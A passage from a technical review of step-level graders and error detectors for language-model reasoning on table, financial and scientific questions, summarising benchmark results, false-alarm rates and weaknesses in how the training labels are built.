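Better step verdicts did not always lead to better answers. Tang and colleagues averaged the step scores to choose among several solutions, but higher averages did not reliably correspond to correct answers. A solution can contain many true but irrelevant steps, and an error in an irrelevant step may not affect the answer. Giving more weight to the last steps raised the accuracy of the chosen answers by 1.1 to 4.6 points. On the two datasets that the 7B grader had not trained on, choosing by its scores was slightly less accurate than a majority vote (53% against 56%, and 60% against 62%).

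Fixed rules are a simpler alternative to having a grader write code. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses them to check particular items, such as an arithmetic equality, and excludes from the score any step that no rule can check. An arithmetic rule alone would pass the Apple solution above.

### A grader built for tables

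*TaTToo* (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a mathematics grader can fail to detect when a solution uses the wrong data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 500 solutions to table questions twice, once with each solution containing the part of the table that the solver had selected, and once with that part replaced by a random part of the same table. The scores were nearly identical in both cases.

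In one example, a question asks for the average prominence of certain mountains, which is how far a peak rises above its surroundings. The solver focused on the columns for country and elevation rather than prominence, but the grader marked the step as correct. Experts also sorted 500 wrong answers, each of which a grader had picked from 32 candidates. In 47.7% of them, the error was in selecting part of the table, and in 34.3% it was in working with the selected part, such as leaving the last item out of a sum.

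Zou and colleagues' own grader, TaTToo, has 8 billion parameters and can run code and look up table cells while it checks a step. They trained it on more than 60,000 examples with step labels, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the labels and for basing its explanations on what the tools returned. The table shows the accuracy of the answer each method chose from 32 candidates. The first three columns cover parts of TableBench, and MMQA has questions that involve several tables.

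| Method of choosing | Numerical reasoning | Fact checking | Data analysis | WikiTableQuestions | MMQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.5% | 77.4% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 20.1% |
| GenPRM, 32B | 74.2% | 79.4% | 30.7% | 73.1% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 75.3% | 79.8% | 32.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| TaTToo, 8B | 78.1% | 82.0% | 34.3% | 74.9% | 30.5% |

With 32 candidates, TaTToo did best on all five, though its lead over much larger graders was only about two to three points. With four candidates, GenPRM was slightly ahead on numerical reasoning. Removing the training reward for using tool results lowered TaTToo's score on numerical reasoning from 78.1% to 74.6%. That version could still call the tools, so the comparison does not isolate the tools' contribution and may understate it.

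All of these are results for choosing among answers, not for monitoring, and they do not include a false alarm rate.

### Graders for finance and science

In *Fin-PRM*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on 3,000 solutions to Chinese financial exam questions. They combined three scores for each step: the share of eight sampled continuations that reached the right answer, a language model's rating of the reasoning, and the same model's check of the step against the reference answer and financial definitions taken from expert explanations.

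The combination gives more weight to higher scores:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k e^{r_k}\, r_k}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}.$$

The step counts as correct if $r$ is above 0.5. Suppose none of the eight continuations reaches the right answer, but the language model gives 0.9 for the reasoning and 1 for accuracy. Then $r$ is 0.80, and the step gets a positive label. The language model's scores can therefore outweigh the continuations, and any mistake in those scores goes into the training data.

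The label for a whole solution has a similar weakness. It is based on a score of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus 1.5 times the share of relevant financial concepts that the solution mentions. The label is positive if the total is above 1.25, so a solution with a wrong answer gets a positive label if it mentions more than five sixths of the concepts. This may do little harm when most training solutions are correct, but it is poorly suited to a monitor that checks numbers.

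When Fin-PRM selected from 16 candidate answers per exam question, it beat a majority vote by 5.1 points, while a mathematics grader of similar size did worse than the vote. Zhu and colleagues also used Fin-PRM to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which then got 62.8% of FinQA questions right. They did not test whether Fin-PRM can find wrong steps in FinQA answers. Benchmarks such as FINCHAIN, whose templates compute every intermediate value, could provide more reliable step labels for such a test.

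Sci-PRM trains a grader to judge calls to scientific software and their recorded results without running anything again, because such calls often take one to five minutes. The training data consist of about 86,000 labelled steps in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. Avoiding reruns makes grading faster, but the grader can only predict whether a calculation is right, whereas an interpreter can establish it.

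### General models checking financial statements

A company could also use a general model to look for errors instead of training a grader. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) tested this on the financial statements of 43 companies. The models received 43 clean sets and 62 sets with one planted error each, such as a net income that differs between the income statement and the cash flow statement. The prompt included a list of common relationships to check and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences.

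| Checker | Errors found | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% |
| Program with 15 fixed checks | 52% | 0% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the clean statements, and seven of those flagged every one. Although they also caught every error, these false alarms make them useless as monitors. Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4 did much better than the newer Claude models.

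Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real differences that were not errors. For Cisco, the model added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged a mismatch with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The addition was right, but the simplified statement left out other current assets that the total included. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, since its checklist described some subtotals as if the statement showed every item in them. Different wording might produce far fewer false alarms.

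The program avoids false alarms because Panda restricted it to relationships that always hold in the clean data. When he extended it to 30 relationships, it found every error but also flagged every clean statement. Checking a total requires knowing which items belong in it. FinVerify's reconstruction of Texas Instruments' assets had a similar problem because it left out inventories.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also depends on how the errors looked. Increasing $532 million by 0.5%, for example, gave $534.66 million, and the decimals stood out among whole numbers. After Panda rounded the planted errors, the model found 79% of them, still without a false alarm. But the test had only 43 clean statements, so the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 8.2%. At that rate, if 20 in 1,000 statements contained an error, the model would find about 16 of them and raise about 80 false alarms.

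The language-model judges in the VeriFin and FinVerify studies also erred in both directions.

### Detectors that compare an answer with its source

Some monitors check only whether the source supports the answer, without using the steps. Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared several of these monitors in *FinReflectKG*, using 755 answers to questions about annual reports. Human reviewers had judged 68% of the answers to be supported. The last column shows the results when the monitors also received facts that another program had extracted from the page, some of which were wrong.

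| Detector | F1 | AUROC | AUROC with extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.863 | 0.722 | 0.550 |
| gpt-oss-120b as judge | 0.849 | 0.718 | 0.547 |
| Vectara's trained classifier | 0.848 | 0.675 | 0.613 |
| Detector of unsupported phrases | 0.827 | 0.662 | 0.513 |
| Similarity of embeddings (Qwen) | 0.824 | 0.650 | 0.644 |
| DeBERTa-v3 entailment model | 0.809 | 0.565 | 0.537 |

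The high F1 scores measure how well a detector identifies supported answers. Accepting all 755 answers would give an F1 of 0.809, the same as the entailment model's score. AUROC is more informative, and it is moderate at best. Extracted facts lowered it for every detector, nearly to 0.5 for the two judges. Kumar and colleagues found that the judges tended to accept these facts even when they contradicted the text. The most common problem was a fact attached to the wrong period.

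These results may understate how well the detectors read the text. The reviewers also rejected an answer if the extracted fact behind it was wrong, which detectors given only the text could not check. But the questions required no calculation, so monitoring calculated figures is harder.

Training on planted errors can produce much higher scores. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) inserted errors into answers from FinQA and TAT-QA and trained small models to find and correct them. One error changed the due date of bonds from September 2018 to August 2008. On numerical errors, the F1 score was 86.0 for a tuned version of Phi-4, 52.2 for OpenAI's o3 and 23.5 for GPT-4.1 mini.

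However, o3 scored 90.3 when the task was only to detect whether an answer contained any error, compared with 97.5 for the tuned model, so o3 may often have noticed a wrong number but put it in a different category. Phi-4 also trained on errors produced by the same procedure as the test errors. Errors that models make on their own could look quite different, so Phi-4's score of 86.0 is not a good estimate of how it would perform in use.

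### Numbers attached to the wrong referent

In a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, Smink (2026) looks for binding errors in the reasoning itself. Smink calls them scoping errors and includes numbers attached to the wrong population, condition or source. Human analysis found such errors in 26.8% of reasoning traces for numerical questions from FinQA and in 44.7% of traces for checking numerical claims.

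On the FinQA questions, 81.8% of scoping errors contributed to a wrong answer, compared with 35.3% in fact-checking. A model that misreads one figure can still correctly judge a claim false, whereas a calculation usually needs every operand to be right. Multiplying the two FinQA percentages suggests that scoping errors contributed to a wrong answer in roughly one in five traces.

Smink's detector extracts the quantities from a reasoning trace and classifies each one as copied from the evidence, derived from other numbers or recalled from the model's training. A language model then checks each quantity with a prompt designed for its type and estimates how much it influenced the answer. The detector combines these judgements into one label for the trace. In the Apple solution, it would check 26,097 against its column heading and give it a high weight because it goes directly into the total.

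The detector agreed only moderately with the human labels and was expensive to run, so Smink trained smaller models to imitate it, which processed traces about 212 times faster. Using scoping scores to choose among several solutions improved results modestly, especially when combined with a correctness score. The thesis is useful evidence that binding errors are common in written reasoning, but it does not yet provide a reliable way to detect them.

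### When the steps do not show the error

A grader can check a model's steps only if it can see them. If a model answers only "57,467", the grader has to do the calculation itself, like any other verifier. Providers can also withhold a reasoning model's working or return only a summary of it.

Even visible steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. This matters less when the steps form a complete calculation, because if the figures and formula are right and lead to the stated number, the number is right however the model found it. The risk is greater when the steps leave out the decision that went wrong. GPT-6 Astra's figure of 256 Take-Two shares for Point72 was in the filing, but it belonged to one member firm. A solution containing only the step "the filing lists 256 shares" has no false step, but it omits the check of whether that line covers the whole group.

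Like a verifier that recomputes the answer, a grader can misread the source the same way the solver did. It also reads the solver's interpretation before judging it, which may make it more likely to agree than a verifier that starts from the question alone. None of these studies measured how often that happens with company filings. In the Apple solution, a grader that misreads 26,097 as the 2025 figure will pass the third step, and its code will then confirm the total of 60,647.
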